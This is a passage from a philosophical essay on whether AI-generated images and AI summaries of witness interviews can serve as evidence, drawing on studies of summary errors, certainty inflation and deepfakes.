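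The argument is about language models, but it seems to apply at least as strongly to an image generator like the one that filled in the lamp without regard to whether the insurer needed to know about it.

### Freiman's "AI-testimony"

Freiman takes a different approach. He observes that standard theories require a testifier to have intentions, to be open to blame and to be a proper object of trust, and that they therefore exclude machines from the start. Yet people do form beliefs from what conversational systems produce. He proposes a separate concept, AI-testimony, with three conditions:

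1. The output states a proposition, or the audience can infer one from it.
2. An AI system generated the content and an algorithm delivered it, with no other person directly involved.
3. Receiving it is, to some degree, like receiving the same thing from a human being.

A phone that reads out a text message from someone's brother does not give AI-testimony, because the brother composed the message. Nor does a defibrillator that plays a recorded instruction to attach the pads. But a virtual assistant does give AI-testimony when it looks up how many vaccine doses people have received and puts the figure into a sentence, because no human composed that sentence. For the audience to gain knowledge from AI-testimony, the proposition it conveys must also be true.

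A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as that the lamp was on. Requiring testimony to contain a proposition seems to exclude pictures, because a picture shows many things without stating any of them. Freiman's weaker wording includes them, provided that the community shares a way of reading the output, as drivers do with sirens and road signs. It is hard to see what that shared reading would be for a photorealistic street scene, because no convention settles whether the picture puts forward the lit lamp, the colour of the van or the number of windows in the restaurant.

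The nephew's image does not clearly meet the other conditions either. He wrote the prompt, kept the result and sent it to the insurer, so a person was directly involved in delivering it. Looking at the picture is also like looking at a photograph, which is not how people usually receive another person's testimony.

Freiman does not try to settle how responsibility divides among the people and institutions behind a system, so his concept would not help the insurer decide where to complain. Bell doubts more generally that revising our concepts helps. He recommends reasoning about AI systems as if they were human testifiers, while remembering that they are not. A user might, for example, compare the track records of two chatbots as she would those of two experts. The analogy helps her decide how far to rely on a system, but it fails when she wants to know who is to blame.

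### The presenter as testifier

Even if the software does not testify, a person may testify through its output. Williams and Bayne describe Philip Nickel's analogy of a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy a bag of flour. The father makes his request through her. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel similarly treat machine speech as speech on behalf of the engineers who designed the system. Butlin and Viebahn also allow that people can use AI systems to generate "proxy assertions".

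Williams and Bayne object that nobody in a chatbot's typical conversations clearly plays the father's part. Löhr's *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* develops the problem with an imaginary future version of Amazon's Alexa that learns from its owner. The owner tells it to turn the oven on at exactly six and comes home to cold food. Amazon can reply that the device is not defective and still has to learn, and that its engineers could neither foresee nor control this failure. Amazon is responsible for defective products, but nobody seems to be responsible for this broken promise. Löhr would rather broaden our notion of responsibility to cover some chatbots than conclude that they do not speak at all.

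These objections have much less force against someone who presents a finished depiction. The nephew saw the picture before he sent it. He could have checked the details, discarded it or explained which parts he meant. *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, a forum essay by TsviBT, similarly argues that people who publish AI-written text should stake some reputation on what they assert and be open to questions about it, and that they cannot avoid responsibility later by explaining that a machine wrote it.

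What the nephew told the insurer is less clear. If his message read "This is how it happened", he vouched for the van's turn and perhaps for everything visible in the picture. If he wrote that he only wanted to show where the van turned, he told her nothing about the lamp. On Lackey's broad definition of testimony, he could still have testified about the lamp without meaning to, if the insurer reasonably took the picture to convey that it was on. Whether that was reasonable depends largely on what he told her about the picture's origin.

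Suppose the lamp was actually off. On the presenter account, the nephew is at fault if he vouched for the whole scene, because he had no grounds for that detail. If the insurer challenged him, it would not help to reply that the generator drew it that way. Sparrow and Flenady, borrowing a distinction from John McDowell, would say that this reply tries to excuse him but does not justify the claim.

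Sparrow and Flenady also warn against holding people responsible for output they never endorsed or could not check. They think a person may properly vouch for a machine if she has the right qualifications and position, which usually includes being able to tell whether the machine is working. The nephew has neither. His vouching gives the insurer somebody to blame, but no more reason to believe the lamp was on, unless he has learned something about the lamp from another source.

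### The system as an instrument

Reading an AI depiction may be more like reading a thermometer than like listening to someone. Goldberg (2017), in *Epistemically engineered environments*, argues that relying on an instrument differs from relying on a speaker but still involves depending on other people. Habgood-Coote explains that people design thermometers, watches and scales to track features of the world, and that their reliability depends on how people design, operate and maintain them. Someone who steps on a scale relies on a whole practice of making and maintaining scales rather than on any particular person's word, and she may hold the people in that practice to its norms. Habgood-Coote treats photographs and videos in the same way.

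Goldberg argues that other people's failures can defeat a person's justification for a belief, even if the person knows nothing about them. In a case that goes back to Bertrand Russell, a man looks at a stopped clock that happens to show the right time. Philosophers usually hold that his belief is true and justified, but too lucky to be knowledge. Goldberg holds that whether it is justified depends on what the man is entitled to expect of others. If people are entitled to expect that somebody checks public clocks, and nobody has checked this one, that failure can defeat his justification.

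The account fits the shopkeeper's sharpened frame well. Suppose a supplier sold the software for examining night-time footage without ever testing it on bicycle lamps, and the software turned a gleam of chrome into a lit lamp. The supplier would be at fault, as a manufacturer is for a badly calibrated scale. If the supplier had warned customers not to rely on small details, the shopkeeper would be at fault for passing the frame on without the warning, or the insurer for ignoring it.

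The nephew's generator, however, is not an instrument for finding out about collisions, because nothing in its design makes the lamps in its pictures depend on the lamps at a particular junction. Treating the picture as a reading is like telling the time from a clock face painted on a wall. The insurer may get the right answer, but if she gets the wrong one, she cannot blame the painter unless he passed the clock off as a working one. Similarly, the generator's developer is not at fault merely because the real lamp was off, but it would be at fault if it had advertised the product as a way to discover what happened in accidents.

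AI systems are also an imperfect match for ordinary instruments because their outputs are harder to explain. An engineer can explain why the column in a thermometer rises with the temperature, but nobody can explain as fully why a large model sharpened a smear into one shape and not another. Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, argues that scientific collaboration requires trust between people who can hold one another accountable, and that opaque AI tools are a problem for this view. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, argues that scientists' entitlement to rely on deep learning rests on philosophically new principles.

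Testing can partly make up for the missing explanation. The insurer's trial with a similar bicycle, the shop's camera and the same software would give her an evidential ratio even if nobody understood how the software worked. Sparrow and Flenady likewise accept that a record of reliability, observed by someone of sound judgement, may be enough. But a trial justifies relying on the software only for the features tested, in similar conditions.

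### The output as an illustration

Newspaper readers don't take the clouds in an artist's impression of a planned bridge or a medieval battle as a report on the weather. Perhaps the nephew's image is likewise an illustration, which helps the insurer imagine the collision but doesn't support any belief about what happened.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) defend a stronger claim about text in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that words have literal meaning only if they are produced with certain intentions, which language models cannot plausibly have. If they are right, a model's sentence about the lamp is not a claim until a person adopts it as her own.

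Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, also thinks that chatbot output is literally meaningless, but adds that people treat it as meaningful in a kind of make-believe. Make-believe can be informative, as in Walton's example of locating an Italian town on the arch of the boot. Nobody believes that Italy is a boot, but the listener learns where the town is. Mallory holds that chatbots can give people knowledge of the world in a similar way, and links this to how people learn from scientific instruments.

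So a make-believe output may still support beliefs about events. Describing Italy as a boot is informative because Italy really has that shape. The lamp in the nephew's picture does not depend on the real lamp in any comparable way. Its evidential ratio is 1, so it is an illustration in the strict sense, whichever theory of chatbots is right.

One picture can combine these roles. If the nephew learned from the cyclist where the van turned, described the turn in his prompt and checked that the image showed it correctly, he can testify about the turn through the picture. The lamp, the wet road and the faces in the restaurant window remain illustration. The insurer cannot see from the picture which parts are his testimony, so he has to tell her.

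If he does, and she still concludes from the picture that the lamp was on, the mistake is hers, and neither he nor the developer has misinformed her. If he lets her think that a camera took the picture, he has misled her about what kind of evidence she has, and is at fault for that even if the lamp was on.

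## AI summaries that read like records

The insurer's fifth depiction is a page that a language model wrote from six police interviews. One sentence reads, "The cyclist's lamp was on." She will probably read it as she would any line in a police file, since the page has a date, a list of witnesses and short statements in the past tense. Meeting notes, clinical notes and draft police reports look much the same. Until recently a person wrote them, often someone who had been in the room, and readers still expect that. But a summary is only a report about a record, in this case the interview transcripts.

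The grammar of AI summaries makes them easy to confuse with records. Most summaries use indirect discourse, which gives the content of what someone said without quoting them. *Indirect Discourse*, a guide from Ohio State's classics department, notes that such reports often seem to give a speaker's exact words but are never guaranteed to. Many readers also tend to trust the software. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, cites BBC research in which just over a third of UK adults said they completely trusted AI to produce accurate summaries.

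### From the junction to the reader

Information about the event passes through the source (the transcribed interviews) and then the model before it reaches the reader. Mistakes at different points along the way can produce the same sentence about the lamp.

| Error | What lies behind "The cyclist's lamp was on" |
|---|---|
| Error in the source | A witness mistook a gleaming bell for a lamp |
| Omission | One witness saw a lit lamp, and two others looked and saw none |
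| Wrong attribution | The interviewing officer suggested that the lamp was on, and the witness could not say |
| Overstatement | A witness said "I think his light was on" |
| Invention | Nobody mentioned a lamp |

The source that an AI summarizes may be a transcript that already contains errors. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) warns that transcription software still makes mistakes that reverse or obscure the meaning of a sentence, and that accents and crying make these mistakes more likely. Officers are unlikely to correct them later, because they will not remember the whole conversation and checking the text against the audio takes a long time. Hertfordshire Constabulary, an English police force, tried such a tool on calls, also used it for summaries and draft reports, and then stopped using it.

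The other errors arise when the model turns the source into new text. The EBU and BBC give examples from answers to questions about the news. ChatGPT attributed to Volodymyr Zelensky a remark that his economy minister had made, although the article it cited named the right speaker. Perplexity produced two quotations about a strike in Birmingham that nobody could find in the cited articles or anywhere else. Copilot relied on an accurate but old source when it reported that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006.

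Even a faithful summary can mislead its reader. If it reads "witnesses saw the lamp", the insurer may assume that all six witnesses saw it, when the model was condensing the accounts of only two.

### A transcript, a summary and Walton's machine

Walton's imaginary machine, which takes in light and prints a description, closely resembles the software that wrote this page. If a witness had said that the lamp was off, the summary would probably have been different, whatever the police, the developers or the insurer believed. Its content depends on the transcripts, and not on the beliefs of anyone summarising them. But the transcripts depend on what the witnesses believed, so the summary can be belief-independent about what a witness said without being belief-independent about the lamp.

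The mistakes are also verbal, as with Walton's machine. Suppose a witness mentions the van and the bicycle together and adds that "his light was on", meaning the van driver's headlight. A model could easily take "his" to mean the cyclist's. Nobody standing at the junction would have confused a van's headlight with a bicycle lamp, but the transcript identifies the light only as "his".

A transcript can contain verbal mistakes too, such as "did see" for "didn't see". It is still closer to a photograph than a summary is, because it keeps details whose importance nobody noticed at the time. If a witness mentioned in passing that the restaurant's sign was flickering, the transcript keeps the remark for anyone who later wonders what a point of light was. A model asked for a one-page summary would very likely leave it out. A wrong word in a transcript also often clashes with the sentences around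 it, while a mistake in a summary can fit in perfectly because the model writes new sentences around it.

### Language models as indirect reporters

The philosopher Ted Mark makes indirect discourse the basis of a theory. In a talk listed in the programme of UC Irvine's *Epistemology of AI Conference* (2026), he proposed that language models can, at least in theory, reliably generate indirect reports of what some speaker would say in response to a prompt. On his account, a reader is justified in believing a claim on the basis of a model's output if four conditions hold:

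1. The speaker is an authority on the subject.
2. There is an utterance in which the speaker asserts the claim.
3. The model reliably reports the content of that assertion.
4. The reader justifiably believes that the model is a reliable reporter of it.

Mark's proposal is attractive because it identifies a testifier without requiring the model to assert anything. The insurer relies on the witness, and the model relays what he said. The first condition seems meant for experts, but we can stretch it to cover a bystander if we count him as an authority on what he was well placed to see.

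It works less well when a model merges two sources. Suppose a taxi driver told the police that he had passed the cyclist near the station ten minutes before the collision, and that the bicycle's lamp was on. A student saw the van hit the bicycle but did not notice a lamp. The summary reads, "Witnesses saw the van hit the cyclist, whose lamp was on." The second condition fails because neither witness said that the lamp was on at the moment of impact. Splitting the sentence into two reports doesn't help. Each witness can vouch for his own half, but the insurer needs the link in time, and that came from the model.

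Journalists at Yle, the Finnish public broadcaster, told the EBU and BBC that AI assistants often combine articles from different dates into one misleading story. In a single answer in May 2025, Copilot named Francis as the current pope and gave the date of his death.

Mark could argue from his phrase "would say" that the merged sentence reports what a careful investigator would say after reading all six interviews. But no such investigator has said anything, so the second condition still fails. If Mark dropped that condition, the reader would be relying on the model's skill at combining statements rather than on anyone's word, and it would be more natural to treat the model as an instrument. John Greco, who spoke at the same conference, discussed four ways of understanding knowledge from generative AI, including one that treats the system as an external instrument. He suggested that different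 ones may suit different technologies. The merged sentence suggests that they may also suit different sentences on the same page.

Mark's fourth condition is also hard for readers to meet. To be justified in thinking that a model reports reliably, the insurer needs some idea of how often its reports are accurate.

### How often summaries of news and science go wrong

The EBU and BBC ran the largest test on news. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of them, most often with sourcing (31 per cent), followed by accuracy (20 per cent) and missing context (14 per cent). Of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotations, 12 per cent had significant problems with those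 quotations.

The 45 per cent figure counts answers with any significant problem, so an entirely true answer could be included because it gave no source. Gemini pulled the average up, with significant sourcing problems in 72 per cent of its answers. The raters also worked for organisations with a stake in how assistants use their articles. The assistants were improving on the BBC's own questions, where the share of answers with a significant problem had fallen from 51 to 37 per cent in about six months.

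Those products are now well out of date, but people still cite the study as the main evidence. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (July 2026) repeated the 45 per cent figure, alongside a survey in which 10 per cent of respondents used chatbots for news. A newer, smaller test was more favourable. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots questions every day for ten weeks and rated the answers to 22 of those questions by hand. Many answers were reliable. The recurring faults were outdated facts, inconsistent attribution and missing caveats, as when a chatbot presented a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied in all four nations.

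Lost caveats are also the main problem with summaries of research. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. It counted a conclusion as generalised if the summary dropped the quantities or the group studied, moved from the past tense to the present, or turned a finding into a recommendation. For example, according to one trial report, drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more of a certain kind of irregular heartbeat. In ChatGPT's summary, coffee "does not" increase these heartbeats, which changes a result about the people in the trial into a claim about coffee in general.

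Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a generalised conclusion. So did 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them, and 80 when the prompt told it not to introduce inaccuracies. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the corresponding figures were 31 and 24. When several models summarised full medical articles, the odds of a generalised conclusion were nearly five times as high as in summaries that experts had written for a medical journal's digest. Peters and Chin-Yee did not check whether the broader claims were false, and some may well be true. But a reader who asks what a study found still gets a different claim from the one its authors made. *Generics in science communication* (2026) suggests that this happens partly because models interpret unquantified statements, such as "parental warmth is protective", more broadly than the scientists who write them may intend.

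### Changes in certainty

The most recent measurements concern how certain a text sounds. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had language models rewrite single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, and had another model judge whether each rewrite expressed more or less certainty than the original. In one case, a radiologist had listed a lung disease as a possible explanation for the X-ray findings, and the rewrite gave it as the explanation. The figures below are for the largest model they tested from each of three companies.

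| Model | News rewrite: more certain | News rewrite: less certain | Medical paraphrase: more certain | Medical paraphrase: less certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 31.0% | 16.2% | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7% | 24.0% | 17.4% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9% | 19.6% | 15.5% | 3.1% |

In most cases, the models made text bolder more often than they made it more cautious, though GPT-5.4 did the opposite with science news. Changes were less common when smaller models worked on whole documents, in tasks that included summarising. In academic abstracts, 15 to 25 per cent of claims changed, and at least three times as many became bolder as became more cautious. Only 2 to 5 per cent of sentences changed in radiology reports. Belem and colleagues treat these document-level results as preliminary because they have not fully checked the method against human judgement.

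Repeated rewriting can make the problem worse. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased medical sentences once, certainty rose in 20 per cent of cases. After it had paraphrased its own output five times, certainty had risen in 40 per cent. This matters when several people summarise a file in turn, each with their own tool. Telling a model to preserve certainty made increases and decreases about equally common, but around 40 per cent of the rewritten scientific sentences still changed in certainty. Such an instruction can therefore remove the average bias while leaving individual sentences unreliable.

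### Police video

Police work is closest to the insurer's case. In *From Weapons to Events*, Mustafa and Husain (2026) tested four AI systems on 118 minutes of footage from 27 public recordings made by British officers' body-worn cameras. Each system listed events, such as a search or a handcuffing, transcribed the speech and labelled who was talking. For the best system, 13.6 per cent of the events it listed had no adequate support in the recording, and it failed to assign 27.7 per cent of utterances to the right kind of speaker (officer, member of the public or other). For the weakest system, the figures were 29.5 and 47.6 per cent.

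The best system had a word error rate of 5.7 per cent, but a transcript with nearly every word right can still attribute a threat to the wrong person. All the systems did worst on recordings full of shouting, where it often matters most who said what.

These are pilot figures. Most of the recordings came from news outlets and showed unusually serious incidents, and no police force has used the best system, which Mustafa and Husain built. An AI judge decided which events were supported. It agreed with human annotators on 96 of 100 test cases, but only 25 of those cases were unsupported events, so its error rate on such events is uncertain. There is even less evidence about tools already in use. According to Mustafa and Husain, two American police departments routinely used a system that analyses the audio from officers' cameras, and nobody assessed its accuracy.

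### "I think his light was on"

Suppose the sentence about the lamp came from a waiter who was clearing tables outside the restaurant. The transcript of his interview reads: "I think his light was on. There was something shining by the handlebars, but I was mostly watching the van." In the summary, this became "The cyclist's lamp was on."

A made-up example shows how much the missing words matter. Suppose that if the lamp was on, a witness in the waiter's position would say so flatly 50% of the time and say "I think it was on" 30% of the time. If it was off, he would say flatly that it was on 5% of the time and say "I think it was on" 15% of the time. The flat statement then has an evidential ratio of 0.50 ÷ 0.05 = 10, and the hedged one has a ratio of 0.30 ÷ 0.15 = 2.

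An insurer who began at odds of 1 to 4 that the lamp was on should put the probability at about 33 per cent after reading the waiter's own words. If she reads the summary and mistakes it for his words, she will put it at about 71 per cent and conclude that the lamp was probably on, which his statement doesn't justify.

She could allow for how often the software drops "I think". If she knows that it does so in 40 per cent of cases, a flat sentence in a summary has a probability of 0.50 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.62 if the lamp was on, and 0.05 + 0.40 × 0.15 = 0.11 if it was off. The ratio is about 5.6, which gives her an estimate of 58 per cent. That is the right estimate for someone who has only the summary, but it is well above the 33 per cent that the waiter's own words support.

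The summary also changes who she can hold responsible for which claim. The waiter gave his word that he had an impression of a light, and warned her that he was watching something else. If the lamp was off, she cannot fairly complain that he told her it was on. Mark's second condition gives the same result, because the waiter never asserted outright that the lamp was on. She may believe on his word only that he thought he saw a light.

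The insurer needs the waiter's words to decide whether he said "I think" just to be polite, as people may often do. His remark about watching the van suggests that he didn't. People disagree about how certain a sentence sounds, and agreement was low among the human judges whom Belem and colleagues recruited.

Summaries seem especially likely to lose spoken hesitation. In *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa, 2026), a small, older model summarised transcripts of 74 long Japanese health videos. Conversational hedges such as "maybe" and "I feel that" fell from about 4.6 per cent of the words to 0.9 per cent, while institutional and technical terms became more prominent. A second model then judged whether each video was sound or misleading. It passed 1 of the 64 misleading videos as sound when given the full transcripts,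 and 32 when given the summaries. It also recognised more of the 10 sound videos from the summaries, so the summaries made it more likely to call either kind of video sound. The judge was a language model and one researcher had labelled all the videos, so the result may not carry over to human readers. But it fits the waiter's case, where the missing words would have made a reader cautious.

### What a link to the source restores

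If the sentence about the lamp linked to the waiter's interview, the insurer could read his testimony, including the hedge, and return to 33 per cent. The hedge works as a defeater, much as the smudged digit did in the original security-camera frame. If the claim were invented, she would find no passage to support it. A link to the audio would let her check the transcription and hear who was speaking.

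A link helps only if it leads somewhere useful and somebody follows it. The EBU and BBC traced one claim in a Gemini answer to an unlinked Wikipedia page, which credited "some media outlets" and cited a newspaper article behind a paywall. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click links. Mustafa and Husain, whose systems attach a time in the recording to every event, say this makes checking easy but warn that it can also make an incorrect claim look checked. They did not measure whether it helps reviewers catch more errors.

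A link also cannot correct an error in its source. Mustafa and Husain write that an event supported by the footage is "faithful to the record, not necessarily to what happened". The waiter may have seen the flickering sign reflected in the handlebars, and his interview would read the same either way.

Omissions are harder to find this way, because a summary has no sentence, and so no link, for what the model left out. If two other witnesses looked at the bicycle and saw no lamp, the link to the waiter's interview will not lead the insurer to their accounts. The insurer would have to search all six transcripts for "lamp" and "light", then read the interviews that contain neither word, in case someone said the bicycle came out of the dark.

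## What viewers may believe when fakes are common

A link back to the waiter's interview helps the insurer only if she can trust what it leads to. Suppose the police filmed the interview, and the driver's lawyer says the film is a deepfake. The insurer can no longer dismiss this as absurd, and anyone embarrassed by a photograph or recording can make the same claim.

### Recordings as a check on testimony

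Rini (2020) argues in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* that recordings matter even to people who never watch them, because recordings help keep testimony honest.

Sometimes a recording corrects false testimony after the event. In 1974, Richard Nixon denied for months that he had known in advance about the Watergate cover-up, and his aides assured the public that he was innocent. He then handed over a tape from June 1972 on which he ordered the CIA to interfere with the FBI's inquiry. Even his closest defenders turned on him, and he resigned within weeks. Recordings can also help when witnesses are honestly confused. Thousands of people saw the assassination of John F. Kennedy and disagreed about where the shots came from, and Abraham Zapruder's film gave investigators something independent to check them against. (The journalist Max Holland thinks it also misled them, because they assumed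 that it covered the whole attack, when the first shot came before Zapruder started filming.)

Rini considers deterrence even more important than correction. Someone who describes a public event knows that a phone or security camera may have recorded it, so even a habitual liar has a reason to be careful. In May 2017, after firing FBI director James Comey, Donald Trump tweeted that Comey had better hope there were no "tapes" of their conversations. No tapes appeared. Rini reports that many observers took this as support for Comey, who must have known that a president might be recording him and so had good reason to tell the truth.

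Rini explains this authority with Cavedon-Taylor's view that photographs give perceptual knowledge, which she extends to sound and video. In a Berlin gallery, she saw an 1857 painting by Leo von Klenze of a temple at Agrigento, in Sicily, which she had visited. Something about the painting seemed wrong. A photograph later showed her that nobody could see the temple from the angle Klenze had painted. She trusted the photograph over the painting because perceptual evidence normally outweighs testimony.

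Rini fears that convincing fakes will destroy the authority of recordings even if they fool nobody. If Nixon had been able to claim that somebody synthesised his voice, the public would have argued about the tape, probably along party lines, and would have wondered about the next one too. After a series of such disputes, which she calls backstop crises, people would trust a recording only as far as they trusted the reputation of the person who made it. Recordings would then provide at most testimonial knowledge, and could not serve as an independent check on testimony. Witnesses would also have less to fear from cameras, because they could call an inconvenient recording a fake.

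An obvious objection is that people have known for a century that photographs can be faked, and testimony has survived. In 1920, Arthur Conan Doyle vouched for photographs of fairies that two girls had made with cardboard drawings. Rini replies that moving pictures are more gripping than stills, and that machine learning lets people flood the public with fakes. She adds that a faker can now answer a challenge quickly. In 2016, a reporter said that Trump's campaign manager, Corey Lewandowski, had grabbed her arm, and the campaign replied that no camera had captured it. Journalists then found two videos, from different angles, showing the grab. The videos were convincing because nobody at the time could have faked two matching ones so quickly.

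Her most interesting reply is that photographs may already have lost much of their authority without anyone noticing, because people could still turn to video. When a photograph looks doctored, critics ask for a video of the same moment, but if they stop trusting video too, they have nothing further to ask for.

### What kind of evidence, and whether to trust it

Magnus objects that Rini merges the question of whether viewers should trust apparent photographs by default with the question of what kind of evidence a genuine photograph provides. His blueprint example showed that default trust does not make a drawing perceptual evidence. He argues that losing default trust likewise does not turn a photograph into testimony.

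Suppose an archivist swears that nobody has altered Nixon's tape. As with the passer-by's photograph, a historian who believes her relies on her word for the recording's history, but not for what it contains.

This seems right, but it doesn't remove Rini's practical worry, which Magnus expressly sets aside. A genuine recording cannot settle an argument if nobody can tell that it is genuine, just as Cohen and Meskin's ambiguous informant was no use to someone who wanted to know about Fido. However, Magnus's distinction suggests a different remedy. If he is right, the public needs only a way to establish that a file is an unaltered recording, rather than photographers who are honest and competent about everything in their pictures, as it would if recordings had become testimony. People can then look for themselves.

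### How much information fakes remove

The philosopher Don Fallis describes the damage fakes do without asking whether photographs have become testimony. In 2019, Axios reported his argument that videos will carry less information once the physics of light no longer constrains them. Atencia-Linares and Artiga (2022) explain in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves* that his measure of this information is, in effect, the evidential ratio.

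Harris (2022), in *Real Fakes*, compares fakes to harmless snakes that look like venomous ones. A coral snake's colouring warns predators that it is venomous. Where harmless king snakes have much the same colouring, the warning is less reliable, although the coral snakes have not changed. In the same way, fakes can make genuine photographs less valuable as evidence, even if cameras have not changed.

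An invented example shows how large the loss can be. Suppose a picture appears to show a minister meeting an arms dealer in a hotel lobby. If they met, the probability that such a picture would appear is 0.5, since someone nearby may or may not have taken one. If they did not meet, the probability is 0.005, perhaps because of a lookalike. The picture is therefore 0.5 ÷ 0.005 = 100 times as likely to appear if they met, and a viewer who began at even odds should be 99 per cent sure that they did after seeing it.

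If there is also a 10 per cent chance that somebody circulates a convincing fake of the meeting, whether or not the meeting took place, the public sees no picture only if there is neither a genuine one nor a fake.

- If they met, the probability of a picture is 1 − (0.5 × 0.9) = 0.55.
- If they did not meet, it is 1 − (0.995 × 0.9), or about 0.105.

The ratio falls to about 5, and the viewer who began at even odds should now be only 84 per cent sure.

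The ratio falls mainly because a picture is now about twenty times as likely to appear when there was no meeting. That probability was so small before that even rare fakes matter. A 1 per cent chance of a fake would cut the ratio from 100 to about 34. The effect is greatest for surprising claims. A viewer who thought there was only a 5 per cent chance of the meeting would once have raised that to 84 per cent after seeing the picture, but with a 10 per cent chance of a fake she raises it only to 22 per cent.

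The absence of a picture, however, is as informative as it was before. A 10 per cent chance of a fake makes seeing no picture a tenth less likely whether or not the meeting took place, so the ratio between the two probabilities stays the same.

With a ratio of 5, the photograph is not much stronger evidence than the sketch from the bus stop, which had an invented ratio of 3. Fallis can therefore explain why recordings might stop settling disputes even if, as Magnus holds, a genuine photograph remains the same kind of evidence. On his account, the loss is also a matter of degree. A second picture by another photographer would restore much of the lost information, unless a faker could easily produce that too.

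Atencia-Linares and Artiga accept that fakes reduce the information in photographs but deny that the threat is serious. They point out that animal signals remain useful despite a good deal of cheating. Nestlings and their parents both benefit when the nestlings beg for food honestly. Some spiders show their weight by shaking a web, and a light spider cannot easily shake it the way a heavy one does. Other signals are too burdensome to fake, and some animals punish cheats. Photography has had similar safeguards. People who share family pictures usually want them to be accurate, newspapers punish photographers who alter their work, and faking a photograph has been harder than taking one. Many fakes also do little harm to the people who believe them.

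The point about effort no longer holds, since the nephew made a convincing night scene by typing a description. Shared interests and punishment still work, but much better in a newsroom or a family album than on an anonymous account. Atencia-Linares and Artiga also note that even cheats need people to keep trusting photographs, since their fakes would otherwise be useless. But this gives an individual faker little reason to stop, because one more fake hardly affects that trust.

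### Digital fake barns

In *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos*, Taylor Matthews questions whether a viewer who believes a genuine picture knows what it shows. He starts from a well-known thought experiment in which Henry, driving through the countryside, points out a barn to his son. The barn is real, but everything else nearby that looks like a barn from the road is a façade. Many philosophers say that Henry does not know he is looking at a barn, because he could easily have pointed at a façade.

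In Matthews's digital version, a radiologist called Derek examines a scan and correctly concludes that it shows no tumour. He doesn't know that a hacker has added fake tumours to the other scans in the batch. Derek has been careful and his belief is reasonable, but he would have been wrong if he had opened another file. Like the observer of the widget under the blue light, he lacks knowledge because of a fact he is unaware of.

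Matthews then asks what happens if only one scan in the batch is fake. On Duncan Pritchard's theory, a true belief is not knowledge if the same basis would have led to a false belief in a close possible situation. A situation is close if it closely resembles the actual one, however improbable it is. For example, a lottery ticket is very unlikely to win, but the world in which it wins differs little from this one. An internet with an occasional convincing fake is also very similar to the one people use. Matthews argues that the theory therefore implies that people do not gain knowledge from online videos, even if nearly all of them are genuine.

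John Greco's theory is more lenient. It requires only that a person's abilities almost always produce true beliefs in the relevant surroundings, so Derek would have knowledge if one scan were fake but not if most were. This seems more sensible, since one forged banknote in a city surely doesn't prevent every shopkeeper there from knowing how much money is in the till.

Matthew Carlson compares doubts about recordings with classical scepticism about the senses, and argues that the differences suggest ways to deal with the problem. An obvious difference is that nobody can check their senses without using them, but someone who doubts a video can question the people who were there.

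Even on Greco's view, whether a viewer gains knowledge from an image depends largely on what counts as the viewer's surroundings. Harris argues that fakes can threaten knowledge even where there are no fakes, if there were likely to be some. Fakes seem more likely to appear in an anonymous feed than among the photographs in a well-run newspaper, so a person who looks at both on the same phone may be in a situation like barn country only while looking at the feed.

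### Practices that punish faking

Digital editing made photographs easy to alter, but Dominic Lopes noticed that it did not destroy trust in them. In a passage that Habgood-Coote quotes, he explains that where photographs serve as evidence, "photo-manipulation is unprofessional, and is punished". On this view, trust in photographs has always depended on professional norms as well as the camera.

Habgood-Coote uses this idea to argue that Rini offers a false choice between a viewer relying on her own perception and relying on the word of a particular person. People also rely on groups whose members follow rules, as Goldberg says they do when they read an instrument. A newspaper reader may not know who took a photograph or who checked it, but she relies on a practice in which staging or altering a news picture can end a career.

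The history of photography supports him. William Mumler sold "spirit photographs", in which a second exposure put a ghost beside the sitter, and after his trial in 1869 a New York newspaper asked who could trust a photograph again. Two years later, Eugène Appert staged pictures of atrocities by the Paris Commune, the city's short-lived revolutionary government. He posed actors, replaced their heads in the prints with those of real Communards, and sold the results with dates and lists of names. In 1898, the editor of a photography magazine wrote that everybody faked. Newspaper photographs later became more trustworthy, more because journalists and photographers began to treat faking as a disgrace than because cameras improved.

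Habgood-Coote concludes that making deepfakes breaks rules that people have often broken before. If breaking them made recordings useless as evidence, people could have learned little from photographs in the nineteenth century either. He also doubts that testimony needs some other kind of evidence to back it up, since people can check one witness against another.

Habgood-Coote's reply explains well why readers may trust a newspaper's pictures, but it gives them less reason to trust pictures from unknown sources. An editor can dismiss a photographer who fakes a picture, but nobody can punish a faker they can't identify, such as the owner of an anonymous account that has since disappeared. Appert also needed actors, a studio and skill at retouching, none of which is needed to make a fake with AI. Habgood-Coote relied partly on the poor quality of the deepfakes of his time, such as a 2022 video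 in which Volodymyr Zelensky's head sat off-centre on his neck, and fakes have improved greatly since then.

How a picture gets its content still matters under the practice. A rule against altering news photographs is useful because an unaltered photograph depends on the scene. No professional rule could make the lamp in the nephew's generated picture depend on the real one. A practice can give viewers good reason to think that a picture is a genuine photograph, but what they can learn from the picture still depends on the camera and the light.

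### Gullibility and excessive distrust

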